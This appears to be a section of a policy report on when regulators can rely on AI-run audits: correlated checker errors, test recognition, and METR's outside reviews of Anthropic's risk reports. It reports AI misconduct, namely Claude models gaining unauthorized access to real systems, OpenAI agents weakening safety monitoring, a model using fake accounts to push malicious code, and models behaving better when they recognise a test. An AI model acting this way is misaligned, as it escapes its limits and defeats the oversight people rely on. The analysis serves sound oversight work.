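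### AI that audits AI

The regulator could have a second AI recheck whatever the first one clears. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both will miss the same problem:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and, for two equally accurate checkers, 1 if both miss exactly the same cases. If two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous systems and their errors are unrelated, both would miss the same system only 0.01% of the time, or an average of 0.005 of the 50 dangerous systems.

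Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' written answers. If the two checkers' errors had the same correlation, both would miss 0.26% of the 50 systems, so the second checker would cut the expected misses from 0.5 to 0.13. That reduction of about three-quarters is well worth having, but independent errors would give a 99% reduction.

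Choosing checkers from different model families did not help much. The researchers also judged each statement from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one such method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly. These models made so many errors that they often overlapped by chance. With checkers that miss only 1% of false statements, correlation would account for about 96% of the shared misses, so diversity could matter more than in the study if it lowered the correlation.

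Agreement between two models can also be misleading. In the worst case, 37% of the statements both models accepted were false, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes. Adding more models may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about as much information as two independent votes.

The study offers the regulator a test that takes little effort and needs no answer key. The regulator gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as "this system can do X" and "this system cannot do X", on separate occasions. If both models accept both statements, both have made an error. In one illustration, two models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test would catch those 6 but miss the other 4, where both models accept the false statement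 and reject the true one, so a clean result does not prove that the checkers are reliable.

An AI audit can also fail because it never examines the relevant files, as happened when Anthropic searched for security incidents. During cybersecurity tests, some Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a setup error connected them to the internet. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent's search, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering files for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A more accurate reader would not have fixed the problem, because those transcripts were never part of the scan.

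Anthropic then ran a much broader search, using a simple scan of the 481 million transcripts to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. Claude may also share blind spots with the other Claude models whose work it was reviewing.

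Automated filters can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

AI reviewers are still the only practical way to look through millions of outputs. A regulator can let them choose which cases people should examine first. But people also need to examine a random sample of the cases the AI passed and check that it received all the files.

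### Outputs without an agreed error

Many outputs of advanced AI can't be checked against a fixed limit the way a track gauge can. When Mythos 5 worked on an open-ended research task, METR saw the model make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Another expert might call the same choices reasonable, and every sentence in a report based on them could be true.

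An AI system's error rate can depend on who is judging. Suppose a strict panel finds serious faults in 8% of its reports and a lenient panel finds them in 1%. If the limit is 2%, the system qualifies for relief from routine audits only under the lenient panel. The regulator can reduce this problem by having both panels judge the same sample before relief begins and settling their differences in written rules. It can also score the parts that have right answers, such as whether a calculation is correct or a cited document exists. Relief should cover only the parts that the regulator can score, because a report could pass all of those checks and still recommend the wrong thing.

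Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence before anyone tries to certify compliance. A regulator deciding whether to exempt a system from routine audits therefore has no pass mark to apply yet. It can fund or require experiments that might lead to one, but it shouldn't treat a favorable opinion as a measured result.

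### Models that recognize a test

An entry test predicts real performance only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in actual use. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test, but an AI model may learn to recognize one without anybody intending it, and then behave more carefully than usual.

Suppose a model recognizes a share q of its test cases and makes no errors on them, but errs at its normal rate on the rest. Its true error rate is then

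measured rate / (1 − q)

If the test shows an error rate of 1%, and the model recognized half the cases and made no errors on them, the true rate is 2%. If it recognized 90% of them, the true rate is 10%. The regulator can't interpret the test without a good estimate of the share of cases the model recognized, and no such estimate is available for most uses.

In a March review of Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its August report, Anthropic concedes that such recognition may be more common than it believes. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in one set of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious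 Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

Planted test cases have the same weakness. Randomly sampling finished work avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the cases after the model has handled them as ordinary requests. This is a strong reason to keep sampling an advanced AI system's work even after an excellent result on the entry test, although sampling remains a poor defense against rare disasters.

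In its March review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator can't have that evidence before a release. Even afterward, a few weeks without a major incident can rule out only the kinds of failure that somebody would have noticed.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

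METR's work on Anthropic's August report shows how far outsiders can confirm a developer's safety claims. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

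A regulator that read only the conclusion that a system is safe could exempt it from routine audits for the wrong reason. If the system is safe because it can't do much harm, the evidence stops being valid as its abilities grow, even if the developer's safeguards stay the same. The exemption should therefore end when the system passes a stated level of ability, which requires tests hard enough to detect when that happens.

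The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, so they could judge the company's argument but not verify the records behind it. Even so, the internal report contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

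Access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The public could not see much of the evidence, even though the evaluator had better access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate concern, and METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have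 read it differently.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If relief from audits had depended on staying below that threshold, the developer and the reviewer could have disagreed about whether it still applied.

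These reviews are useful evidence about a developer, and probably better than anything the public would otherwise have, but they don't provide an error rate. A regulator that relies on such a review should have its own legal right to see the redacted evidence, and should decide in advance who settles a disagreement about a threshold.

### Three outputs compared

The same tests lead to different answers for a prescription renewal, AI-written software for a power grid, and a safety evaluation that a developer's AI runs on the developer's own models.

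| Test | Prescription renewal | Power-grid software | Automated safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed error? | Yes, if an independent panel applies written rules | Partly, since a specification can omit a situation | Not for the most important claims |
| Are there enough cases to measure errors? | Yes, for common drugs and conditions | No, since there are few releases and each is different | No, since there are few known dangerous models |
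| What could one shared flaw do? | Harm many patients with the same condition | Disable many sites at once | Clear every dangerous model of one kind |
| What else would reveal an error? | Pharmacists and hospital records | Tests before installation, or a power cut | Outside investigations, or an incident |
| What relief could good evidence support? | Fewer reviews, with a permanent random sample | Less line-by-line reading, with approval of every release | Relief for clerical steps only |

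Prescription renewal is the best candidate for lighter review because a regulator can measure errors, stop the next refill and compare a new model with the old one on stored requests. Utah's first results do not yet justify lighter review, but a better system could qualify. The main danger is a flaw that affects one group of patients. If 2% of patients have kidney disease, a random sample of 250 renewals will include about five of them. If the system mishandles a tenth of such patients, reviewers have only about a 41% chance of seeing even one of these errors. The sample should therefore include extra patients from groups like this.

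**The grid software** needs a different kind of check because a utility may install only a few updates a year. Suppose an update goes to 200 substations and has a fault that occurs at each one about once every 10,000 hours. A 300-hour trial at one substation would have about a 97% chance of missing it, yet the fault would occur somewhere on the grid about every two days. If a particular date triggers the fault instead, all 200 substations could fail together, and installing the update at a few sites first would give no warning unless testers set the clocks forward.

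A computer-checked proof can show that a program meets its written specification for every possible input, which sampling cannot do. With such a proof, the regulator could reasonably stop requiring people to read every line. Engineers should still examine the specification and approve each release, because the proof covers only the situations that someone wrote down. That review takes little work compared with the harm a blackout would cause.

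**The automated safety evaluation** should not qualify at present. Its output is an audit, so exempting it would leave nobody checking whether dangerous models pass. The evaluator may share the tested model's blind spots, the model may recognize the test, and the developer gains from a good result. Outsiders could test the evaluation on models with deliberately planted faults. But even if it caught all 10 models in such a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, and real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones. The exemption could safely cover steps that anyone can repeat, such as formatting reports or adding up benchmark scores. The evaluators' choice of tests, the completeness of the transcripts and the final safety judgment would still need outside review.
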